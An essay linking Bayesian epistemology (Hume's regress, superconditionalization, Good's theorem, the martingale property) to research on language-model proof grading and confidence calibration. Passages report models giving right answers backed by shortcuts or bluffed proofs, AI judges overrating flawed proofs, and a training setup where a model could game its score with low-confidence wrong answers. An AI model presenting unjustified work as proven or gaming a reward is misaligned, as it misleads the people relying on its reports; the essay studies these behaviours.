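In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that doubt about one's own reasoning, consistently applied, destroys every belief. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so someone who adds a column of figures should be a little less confident in the total. Their estimate of how often they make mistakes could also be wrong, so they should reduce their confidence again, and so on without end. Hume concluded that no finite amount of confidence could survive infinitely many reductions. If each one multiplies confidence by 0.99, then 200 rounds leave 13 per cent of it, just as 200 steps did, and further rounds bring it as close to zero as one likes.

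Endless reductions in confidence are not enough to make the argument work, because their total effect is limited if they shrink fast enough. If the successive doubts are one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, confidence never falls below 0.89.

The multiplication is a mistake in any case, because it treats the belief as false whenever any judgement in the series is unsound. The same reasoning would apply to the belief that the total is wrong, so both credences would fall to zero, although they must add up to 1. Doubt about a calculation should move a person back towards the credence they had before calculating. Doubt about an estimate of one's own reliability may not change anything. An accountant who thinks 90 per cent of their totals are right, and then admits that the true figure could as easily be 85 or 95, should still expect 90 per cent of them to be right.

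Reflection can also raise confidence. Hume remarked that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof with each reading, and still more when friends approve of it. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 that a derivation is sound. A check passes every sound derivation but misses the fault in 30 per cent of faulty ones. If the derivation passes, the credence rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.93. Passing a second, independent check with the same miss rate would raise it to 0.98. But if the same person rereads the proof in the same way, they will probably miss the same fault, so the second reading should add very little.

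Hume himself answered that nature compels us to keep judging, and that the mind cannot sustain such strained reflections for long. This explains why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are justified in keeping them.

### Becoming certain of something false

In practice, people often finish a calculation and become certain of the result, leaving no room for a mistake. Pettigrew's argument for superconditioning (deleting the worlds one has ruled out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest) only partly covers such cases. It allows the thinker to learn something false, but it counts gains and losses only in the worlds that remain. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, point out that if the thinker has ruled out the actual world by mistake, the argument does not show what happens there.

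They illustrate the gap with a person who has a credence of 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". On becoming certain of E, this person should move to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in X, but plans to adopt 0.4 instead. An opponent can sell the person two tickets beforehand: one for 40 cents that pays a dollar if X and E are both true, and one for 8 cents that pays 40 cents if E is false. Once the person is certain of E, the opponent buys a ticket from them for 40 cents that pays a dollar if X is true. If E is true, the person loses 8 cents whether X is true or false. If the person is certain of E but E is false, they lose 68 cents if X is true and gain 32 cents if X is false, so the loss is no longer guaranteed.

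Staffel and De Bona therefore start from a different principle, which Pettigrew had defended for ordinary possible worlds. It requires a person's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences they might have later. Staffel and De Bona prove that anyone who violates it is open to a loss in every personally possible world, including those the person later rules out, and that some alternative would be more accurate in all of those worlds. They add the condition that each set of later credences must be compatible with certainty in whatever the person has taken themselves to learn.

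In the example, the person will become certain either that E is true or that E is false. Their later credence in E will be 1 or 0, and these average to 0.8 only with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their later credence in "X and E" will be 0 if they become certain that E is false, so it must be 0.5 if they become certain that E is true, for the average to be 0.4. Conditionalization also prescribes 0.5, and the derivation does not assume that E is true.

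The authors then ask whether they have proved too much. Their character Bob wants to hang a swing for his children and calculates whether the tree can bear it. The calculation is well within his abilities, but he makes an error and gets the answer that the swing is safe. The rule tells him to update on this result, which leads him to conclude that he can build the swing. They consider five responses:

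- Accept the verdict. Bob reasons well from his own point of view, just as he would if a tree expert he had no reason to distrust had named the wrong species.
- Accept the rule but supplement it. The rule says what follows from Bob's certainty, and separate norms say whether he should have become certain. Standard Bayesian theory needs such norms too, since it allows people to conditionalize on a lucky guess.
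- Treat the theory as a description of how people reason. But if it fits any behaviour at all, it predicts nothing, and if it excludes some behaviour, it can serve as a norm after all.
- Deny that Bayesian theory should model logical learning. On this view, it describes which credences a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person has worked them out.
- Insist that only truths can be learned, so that Bob has violated a norm, perhaps excusably. The theory does not contain that norm, so this response turns into a version of the second.

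Staffel and De Bona reject the third and fifth responses and leave readers to choose among the rest. Supplementing the rule seems to fit Bob's case best, because his fault, if he has one, is becoming certain. He could instead have updated on the fact that his calculation came out as "safe". If he began at 0.5 and such calculations give the wrong answer one time in twenty, whether or not the swing is safe, his credence that it is safe should be 0.95. With children on the swing, the remaining doubt is a good reason to check the calculation. Eva and Hartmann's scientist can also update without becoming certain that a theory is the only good explanation.

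Still, nobody can reason this way at every line of a long derivation. A reasoner has to treat earlier lines as settled while working on the next, and the theorem shows how to do so coherently even if one of those lines is false. The reasoner can allow for mistakes at the end, when judging the derivation as a whole.

### Grading the proof as well as the answer

That allowance should depend partly on how often a language model's right answers come with bad arguments. In early 2025 this seemed to happen very often. Models were already doing well in contests that ask only for a number, but *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had experts grade their full proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 25 per cent, and all the others scored under 5 per cent.

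By 2026 the best models wrote excellent proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports results on the 2026 Olympiad, where a jury of three models graded the proofs and people then reviewed them. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the proofs and 92.3 per cent on problems that asked only for a final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0 per cent on the proofs and 78.3 per cent on the final-answer problems. The two sets of problems were different, and one contained only six, so these gaps do not show how often a right answer had a faulty proof.

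*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) provides a tighter limit. It tested models on 382 contest problems and gave credit only for right answers with complete justifications. GPT-5.6 Sol earned credit on 93.4 per cent, so, barring grading errors, it gave a right answer with an incomplete justification on at most 6.6 per cent.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) scored the same solutions both ways in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of model judges looked for shortcuts at the step each problem was meant to test, such as guessing a formula or generalising from a few cases. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled without seeing any model's verdict, the panel missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. The last two columns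 below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Right answers without a shortcut (%) | Shortcut solutions that were right (%) | Other solutions that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 46 | 49 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 42 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 26 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 21 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 7 | 14 |

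About a fifth of GPT-5.5's right answers came from shortcuts, compared with 44 per cent of GPT-4.1's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) likewise found that the gap between answers and reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

The fourth column roughly estimates how often a conclusion is true when its derivation fails. Taking a shortcut hardly lowered GPT-5.5's chance of a right answer but halved Claude Opus 4.8's. The panel's errors make this contrast less clear, and models may take shortcuts mostly on problems whose answers are easy to guess.

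A shortcut can also be conclusive. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root of that number and tried primes near 200,162 until six of them gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer is correct.

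Partial credit can reverse the gap between answer scores and step scores. On the olympiad physics problems in *PhysElite* (2026), every model scored higher for its steps than for its final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1 per cent of the answers right, and its step score was about twice as high. A single bad step can make the final answer wrong but take only a few marks off the derivation.

Graders make mistakes too. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an automatic answer-matching program with a GPT-5.5 judge, and traced about a third of their 127 disagreements to mistakes by the judge. In some cases, GPT-5.5 gave credit to a response that stopped before reaching an answer.

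Repeated grading helps less than expected, because judges tend to miss the same faults. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from Nvidia's Nemotron models that accepts a proof only if all 16 of its judgements give full marks. In a sample of 300 proofs, this rule accepted about 1 per cent of the incorrect ones and rejected 81 per cent of the correct ones. One of the 25 accepted proofs reached a conclusion that a counterexample refutes, yet eight further judgements by a third Nemotron model also passed it. If each judgement had an independent 50 per cent chance of missing the fault, all 24 would miss it about once in 17 million cases.

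AI judges also overrated proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own judges and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both put its score at about 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave it 30, enough for a gold medal. The whole difference came from two problems on which both sets of judges gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point out of seven. Because models from four companies overrated the same proofs, their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent checkers.

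Stronger models wrote complete proofs for the whole contest. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under a standard that gives no marks if any essential step is unproved. The newest models also seem better at telling when they lack a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to prove statements that recent research had refuted, and in 168 responses it never claimed to have succeeded. On research questions that asked for a final answer, it got 13 wrong and presented all 13 answers as guesses.

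## When longer thinking makes a belief more accurate

A model that presents its wrong answers as guesses, as GPT-6 Astra did with all 13, has more accurate beliefs than one that is sure of them. Experiments on reasoning models have given mixed results on whether longer thinking brings this kind of accuracy. A theorem in decision theory seems to suggest that it should. According to the theorem, rational thinkers should expect free information to improve their decisions and beliefs, or at worst to leave them no worse. The theorem's assumptions help to explain the mixed results.

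### Good's theorem

The theorem is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, the same year as Hacking's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out two forerunners: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Pettigrew thinks Savage also knew the result by 1954.

Suppose a person has to choose between several options on Wednesday, and can find out on Tuesday which of the possible results E₁ to Eₖ is the actual one. Let a be the option that looks best without this information, and aᵢ the option that will look best after the result Eᵢ. Given Eᵢ, the expected value of aᵢ must be at least as high as that of a, since otherwise the person would stay with a. This holds for every result, so it also holds for the average over all the results, weighted by their probabilities:

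P(E₁) × V(a₁ | E₁) + … + P(Eₖ) × V(aₖ | Eₖ) ≥ V(a)

Here V stands for expected value. So on Monday, the person should expect to choose at least as well on Wednesday with the information as without it, and better if some result they consider possible would change their choice.

Suppose someone offers the π bettor a 15-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. With a credence of 0.1 in a 7, the bettor should decline, and so gains nothing. A bettor who can calculate the digit first has a 0.1 chance of finding a 7 and buying the ticket for a profit of 85 cents, and otherwise declines. The calculation is therefore worth 8.5 cents on average. If the ticket cost $1.20, no result would make it worth buying, so the calculation would be worth nothing.

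Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem for accuracy. It applies to any strictly proper measure, meaning one on which a person whose credence is 0.7 expects a better score from 0.7 than from any other number. The Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 or 0), is one example. On such a measure, thinkers should expect free information to make their credences more accurate, unless they are certain that it will not change them.

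In the example of Bob and his swing, Bob starts with a credence of 0.5, which gives him an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If he allows for his calculation's error rate of one in twenty, he will move to 0.95 or 0.05, and his expected score will fall to 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The expected improvement in the Brier score always equals the variance of the later credence, which measures how far the information is likely to move it. Bob's credence will move up or down by 0.45, so the variance is 0.45², or 0.2025, which is the difference between the two scores.

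### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on several conditions:

- The possible results form a partition, so exactly one of them is the actual one, and the thinker will learn which.
- The thinker's starting credences are coherent.
- The thinker will update by conditionalization.
- In the practical version, the thinker will choose the option with the highest expected value.
- The information is free, and getting it does not affect the facts on which the success of the options depends.

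A truth table fits the first condition well, because each row must come out true or false. A long chain of thought fits it less well. Nobody can list in advance all the arguments a model might write, so neither the model nor its user can have a credence in the answer conditional on each argument. They can use a coarser partition, such as the set of possible final answers, but this discards any evidence the arguments provide.

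The third condition is easy to break when calculations are fallible. Bob breaks it if he becomes certain of whatever answer he calculates, and how much accuracy he loses depends on the error rate. The table gives his average Brier score when his starting credence is 0.5.

| How often the calculation is wrong | No calculation | Allowing for error | Becoming certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
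| 20 per cent | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 30 per cent | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If Bob correctly allows for error, calculating never makes his beliefs less accurate on average. He gives a worthless calculation no weight, so it doesn't change his beliefs. But if he always becomes certain of whatever answer he gets, calculating makes his beliefs less accurate on average when his error rate exceeds one in four.

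The theorem also concerns what thinkers should expect given their own beliefs. Someone who believes their calculations fail one time in twenty will expect to gain from them, even if the calculations actually fail half the time. A coherent reasoner can make this mistake, and so can satisfy every condition on the list and still become less accurate by thinking.

### When a calculation is worth its cost

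Thinking takes time and effort, and Hacking used the theorem to work out how much of it is worthwhile. In his example, a bettor can stake money on products of binary numbers. The bettor expects to win 80 cents without calculating and $2.40 after calculating, and each step of the calculation costs 25 cents. Calculating raises the expected winnings by $1.60, so it is worthwhile if it takes no more than six steps, which cost $1.50.

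The bettor has to judge the calculation as a whole. The first step costs 25 cents and may settle nothing by itself, so someone who asked before each step whether that step alone was worth the money might never begin. A model that stops as soon as the next hundred tokens seem unlikely to change its answer could likewise miss a longer calculation that would have changed it.

This reasoning could lead to a regress. Working out that the calculation is worth $1.60 is itself a calculation that takes time. The bettor could first check whether that calculation is worth doing, and before that whether the check is worth doing, and so on, and would never get to the binary numbers.

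Hacking's theory allows the regress to stop at any point, because it does not require people to calculate a credence before they hold it. A rough opinion about the value of a calculation is as legitimate as the bettor's credence of 0.1 in a digit of π. The bettor can act on that opinion immediately, or refine it first if that seems worthwhile. A decision based on a rough opinion is only as good as the opinion, but experience can improve it. People who have multiplied many binary numbers know roughly how long it takes and how often they make mistakes. Similarly, a developer can measure how much a model gains from longer thinking on thousands of problems, and set a limit on its thinking in advance.

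Pettigrew uses the same comparison to explain when people deserve criticism for not reasoning. A logic teacher who has derived De Morgan's laws a hundred times has no excuse for doubting them, but a first-year student may have one, because the derivation takes the student far more effort. To compare effort with gains in accuracy, the thinker must also decide how much effort a given improvement is worth.

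A thinker's credences do not always fix the weights of all the worlds they have not ruled out. When they don't, Pettigrew requires the thinker to reason only if the expected gain is worth the effort under every set of weights that fits their credences. This works for the student with a credence of 0.9 in Peirce's law. Every such set puts 0.1 on worlds where the law fails, so the student should always expect settling the question to improve their Brier score by 0.09. But the thinker who has not noticed that C is "A or B" is never obliged to look, however little effort it takes, because under some sets that fit their credences, noticing it would change nothing. Under Pettigrew's rule, we can criticise people for leaving open a question they have an opinion about, but the rule is much weaker when the question has not occurred to them.

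### How to measure calibration

Most experiments on reasoning models ask the model to state its confidence in its answer as a number. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

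Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.6 to 40 answers, of which 22 are right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. Weighting each difference by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model in this example, and 1 for a model that gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong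 one.

Good's theorem covers the Brier score but not the ECE, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.25. If longer thinking makes it right nine times in ten, and it now gives every answer a confidence of 1, its calibration worsens to an ECE of 0.1, but its confidence is closer to the truth, with a Brier score of 0.1. So an increase in ECE does not by itself contradict the theorem.

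### Longer reasoning on hard questions and obscure facts

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning depth affects two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each model answered sets of questions at low, medium and high effort. The paper's summary reports that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average over all the questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration.

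The average combines very different results across question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered the ECE by 5.5 per cent. On StrategyQA, whose questions require a few unstated steps of inference, accuracy and ECE barely changed. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more.

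Mei and colleagues also analyzed separately the questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces mistaken lines of thought. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because even a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives every answer 0.5 confidence. After longer thinking, it gets 90 right and gives every answer 0.9. Its calibration is perfect both times, but on the ten questions it got wrong both times, its confidence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

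The SimpleQA result is better evidence of a real problem because it does not depend on selecting questions by outcome. The pattern across all the question sets combined is also better evidence. As effort increased, a larger share of answers had a stated confidence between 90 and 95 per cent, but a smaller share of those answers were right.

Another experiment by the same group suggests that the kind of thinking matters as well as the amount. They gave a fresh copy of the model the first copy's chain of thought and asked how confident it was in the original answer. With neutral instructions, average calibration became slightly worse. When they told the second copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In terms of Good's theorem, a search for flaws has possible results that would raise confidence and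 others that would lower it, while restating the same argument has only one likely result and so should hardly change anyone's confidence.

### Judging what experts think

The most negative result comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with the experts' confidence, from low to very high. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. "Accuracy" here means choosing the experts' label, and "overconfidence" means choosing a higher one, so the study does not measure a model's confidence in its own answers.

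In one study, researchers varied the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking. Without thinking, it chose the right label 41.7 per cent of the time. A budget of 64 to 192 tokens raised accuracy to up to 45.0 per cent, but accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent at 768 tokens and recovered only to 41.7 per cent at the maximum of 24,576. Its labels were on average 6 per cent too high without thinking and 21.3 per cent too high with 384 tokens. In a second task, the model judged how firmly experts had classified substances as causes of cancer, and its accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 per cent as soon as thinking was enabled.

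Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each accuracy figure is based on 300 statements and has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. But the labels clearly did not become more accurate as the budget grew, even when it reached thousands of tokens.

Letting the models search the web had a far larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent and Flash's from 45.0 to 88.3. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models lacked evidence more than reasoning ability. But the gain probably overstates how well the models weighed the evidence. The IPCC reports are online, with each label printed in brackets after its statement, so the models may simply have looked up the answers.

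A much smaller language model provides better evidence that the models lacked information. It has 355 million parameters and reached 53.7 per cent without any search, after training on other labelled statements from the same reports. That training showed it how the panel assigns labels, which a model without such training cannot work out by thinking longer about a statement.

### Does confidence drift upwards?

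*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) suggests how longer thinking could cause overconfidence. In this account, a model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens of its chain of thought. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the model tends to write things that agree with that hypothesis. The growing agreement raises its stated confidence, even though whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess.

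One study tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on 47 questions designed to invite a particular mistake. It used prompts that called for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning requested | Share right | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.104 | 0.249 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.050 | 0.336 |
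| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.015 | 0.245 |

These figures give little support to the idea of drift. The model was most accurate, and least overconfident by both measures, when it reasoned the most. Its accuracy also rose from 46 to 74 per cent, which conflicts with the proposed explanation, since a model that never departed from its first guess could not have improved. The authors accept that real models sometimes revise their hypotheses.

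The measurements also have problems. The ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in the ECE. All four reported ECEs are much smaller than the differences beside them, so the two columns cannot both be right for the same set of answers. The researchers could score both an answer and a confidence in only 42 per cent of the responses. Hesitant responses may have been excluded more often, which would make the model look more confident than it was. The study tested its larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning, so those results provide no evidence about drift.

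Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule for when a model should stop thinking. At intervals, the system compares the model's stated confidence with an independent estimate of its accuracy, such as the share of five separate continuations that reach the same answer. If the stated confidence exceeds the estimate by more than 0.1, the model stops and gives its current answer. They note that the rule still needs testing, and that it would fail if all five continuations made the same mistake.

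Good's theorem suggests a different response. If a model is overconfident, the system can lower the confidence it reports and let the model keep thinking. It should stop the model only when more thinking is unlikely to change the answer enough to justify the extra computation. When separate continuations reach different answers, the question is still unsettled, and more thinking may be most useful then.

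### Confidence before and after thinking

Before it thinks, a model can estimate how likely it is to solve a question, and afterwards it can estimate how likely its particular answer is to be right. Both estimates can be called confidence, but most studies measure only one of them. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give both. The model writes one number as soon as it has read the question, then thinks and answers, and then writes a second number.

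The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and high-scoring ones become more likely. The model attempts each question several times, and the program checks every answer. It scores the first number against the share of all the attempts that were right, and the second against 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each score is 1 minus the squared difference. The model also earns a point for a right answer and another for following the format. Without the point for a right answer, it could score well by giving wrong answers with very low confidence.

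Suppose six of eight attempts at a question are right. The best first number is 0.75, however the next attempt turns out. A second number of 0.9 scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 if the attempt was right, but only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if it was wrong. The model can therefore score higher on the second number by noticing signs of error in its own chain of thought.

Finlay and colleagues argue that each number needs its own target, but their argument is stronger for the second number than for the first. Suppose the model succeeds on three quarters of its attempts. If the program scored the first number against single attempts, it would compare that number with 1 three quarters of the time and with 0 otherwise, so the best number on average would still be 0.75. Using the average of all eight attempts mainly makes the training signal less noisy. But if the program scored the second number against the average,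 the model would learn to write 0.75 after both right and wrong attempts, ignoring what its thinking had revealed.

In early trials, the model's first numbers narrowed to a handful of values. All attempts at a question share the same target for the first number, so if the model writes similar first numbers each time, the scores hardly differ and the training has almost nothing to reinforce. The researchers solved this by training only the first number at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

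They trained both models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and compared them with simplified versions of earlier methods that use only one number. On new problems of the same kind, the 7-billion model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best earlier method. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC. The 30-billion model had the lowest ECE, 0.022, but only narrowly, and other methods had slightly better Brier scores. Compared with models trained only to give right answers, accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower for the 7-billion model and 1.6 points lower for the 30-billion model.

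The next table shows how well the second number worked on four sets of questions. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the Brier score a model would get if it always gave its average accuracy as the second number.

| Questions | Model size (billions) | Right answers (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | 78.0 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
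| Mathematics | 30 | 81.7 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 63.0 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| TriviaQA | 30 | 57.0 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| GPQA | 7 | 38.2 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| GPQA | 30 | 58.0 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | 5.0 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA | 30 | 4.9 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On mathematics and on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the models' confidence was much more informative than a constant value. On SimpleQA it was much less accurate than a constant value, even though the smaller model's ECE was well below that of every earlier method. The models got only about one SimpleQA answer in twenty right, and their training on mathematics had not calibrated them for such low accuracy.

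To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers also trained versions with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the swapped 7-billion model had a slightly better ECE (0.024) and Brier score (0.126) but a lower AUROC. For the 30-billion model, swapping raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. On the three unfamiliar sets of questions, swapping raised the ECE for both models, by 0.118 to 0.145 for the larger one. Matching the targets therefore seems to help most when the questions differ from those used in training. On familiar questions, knowing how often the model solves a problem may be almost as useful as examining the particular answer.

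The comparison also gives some evidence about whether thinking makes a model's confidence more accurate. One of the earlier methods asks the model for its confidence only before it thinks. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 82.8 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.143, almost exactly the score it would have had if it had always given 0.828. Its AUROC was 0.508, barely better than chance. The CALIBER version, using the confidence given after thinking, had a Brier score of 0.115 and an AUROC of 0.797. These are separately trained models, so the difference is not purely an effect of thinking. But it fits Good's theorem, because the chain of thought contains information about whether the answer is right, and training can teach a model to use it.

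Training that rewards only right answers does not teach a model to allow for the possibility of error. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 78.9 per cent of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.211 and a Brier score of 0.210, as one would expect if it reported almost complete certainty every time. The 30-billion-parameter version behaved the same way on SimpleQA, where it got 5.1 per cent of the answers right and had an ECE of 0.942.

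### Which assumption fails

The SimpleQA results violate the conditionalization condition. A model that never stored a fact will produce much the same kind of reasoning whether its guess is right or wrong. That reasoning has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so conditionalizing on it would leave the model's confidence roughly unchanged. Mei and colleagues found that confidence rose anyway, as if the additional text were additional evidence.

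The fall in accuracy on the climate statements needs a similar explanation. A thinker who conditionalizes can always give a useless argument no weight, so they should not expect to do worse after hearing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did worse with several hundred tokens of thinking than with none, which suggests that it gave weight to arguments that had little to do with how the panel chose its labels. Alternatively, the model may have updated sensibly but started with mistaken credences about the panel's habits.

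Drift, if it works as proposed, would break the same rule in another way. When a model writes text because it has already accepted a hypothesis, that text is not evidence for the hypothesis, since the model would have written similar text to support a wrong one. Confidence also increased on questions that were answered wrongly at every level of effort, but this need not violate any assumption.

These results don't show how the strongest current models behave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, while Llama-3.1-8B and both CALIBER models are small. GPT-6 Astra labelled its wrong answers as guesses, which suggests that at least one newer model judges its own answers much better, but that test did not vary how long the model thought.

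The results fit the distinction between questions that a model can settle by thinking and questions that require facts it lacks. For the second kind, a search is likely to help more than any amount of thought. Many questions fall between the two, because a model can sometimes check a half-remembered fact against others. This may be why CALIBER's confidence worked well on TriviaQA and badly on SimpleQA.

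A model can't tell from its initial confidence alone whether thinking will help. It may start at 0.5 because it hasn't yet done a calculation that would settle the question, or because it is guessing between two dates. If thinking is equally likely to move its confidence to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected improvement in the Brier score is 0.4², or 0.16. If thinking will leave its confidence at 0.5, the improvement is zero. To choose well between thinking, searching and answering immediately, a model has to predict how far its confidence is likely to move, much as Good's chess program looked further ahead when another move of analysis was likely to change its estimate. Finlay and colleagues report that, on the three unfamiliar sets of questions, thinking raised their 7-billion-parameter model's confidence by an average of about 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by about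 4 when the answer was wrong.

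## Predictable belief changes and selected arguments

A model may be able to predict how far thinking will move its confidence, but a coherent thinker cannot expect the movement to go in a particular direction. Suppose that some thinking will end in exactly one of the results E₁ to Eₖ. The laws of probability divide the present credence in a hypothesis H among them:

P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₖ) × P(H | Eₖ)

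A thinker who conditionalizes will have credence P(H | E₁) after the result E₁, and likewise for the other results. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the thinker's possible later credences, weighted by how likely the thinker considers each one. So the expected later credence equals the present one. This is called the martingale property.

Someone who expects to be more confident in H tomorrow already thinks that the reasons still to come favour H on balance. That is a reason to be more confident today, and once they have taken it into account, they can no longer expect a rise.

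"Expect" here refers to the average outcome, not the most likely one. The π bettor, who has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7, is 90 per cent sure that calculating it will lower this credence to 0. The 10 per cent chance of a rise to 1 balances this likely but small fall.

The property also limits how much a credence should swing. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. For a credence p, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is also its expected Brier score, and the movement is the squared change. Bob's swing already showed this equality for a single update, but it also holds over a series of updates. A reasoner that goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and back has moved by 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 without becoming any more certain. That can happen once by chance,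 but a reasoner that does it regularly is overreacting.

None of this requires logical omniscience, because the derivation uses only conditionalization and the rule that credences in exclusive results add up, and both apply to Hacking's thinker. For example, Pettigrew's thinker has a credence of 1/4 in A and 1/6 in A and B both being true, and is about to learn whether both are true. The credence in A will become 1 if they are and 1/10 if they are not, so its expected value is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, which equals the current credence. Staffel and De Bona's principle leads to the same condition, even for thinkers who may become certain of something false.

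When a thinker isn't omniscient, others may be able to predict a change in the thinker's credence that the thinker can't. Someone who has already calculated a 7 knows that the bettor's credence in 7 is about to rise, but the bettor does not. The property rules out only changes that thinkers could predict from their own credences, and it does not cover results they have never considered.

### The Martingale Score

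He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test of language models. They estimated a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, for many questions, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if earlier beliefs do not predict the changes. A positive slope means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of an existing opinion regardless of the evidence.

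They tested six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the V3 and R1 models from DeepSeek, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4) on three kinds of question:

- forecasts of events, from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views
- decisions to accept or reject papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, based on reviews from the site OpenReview

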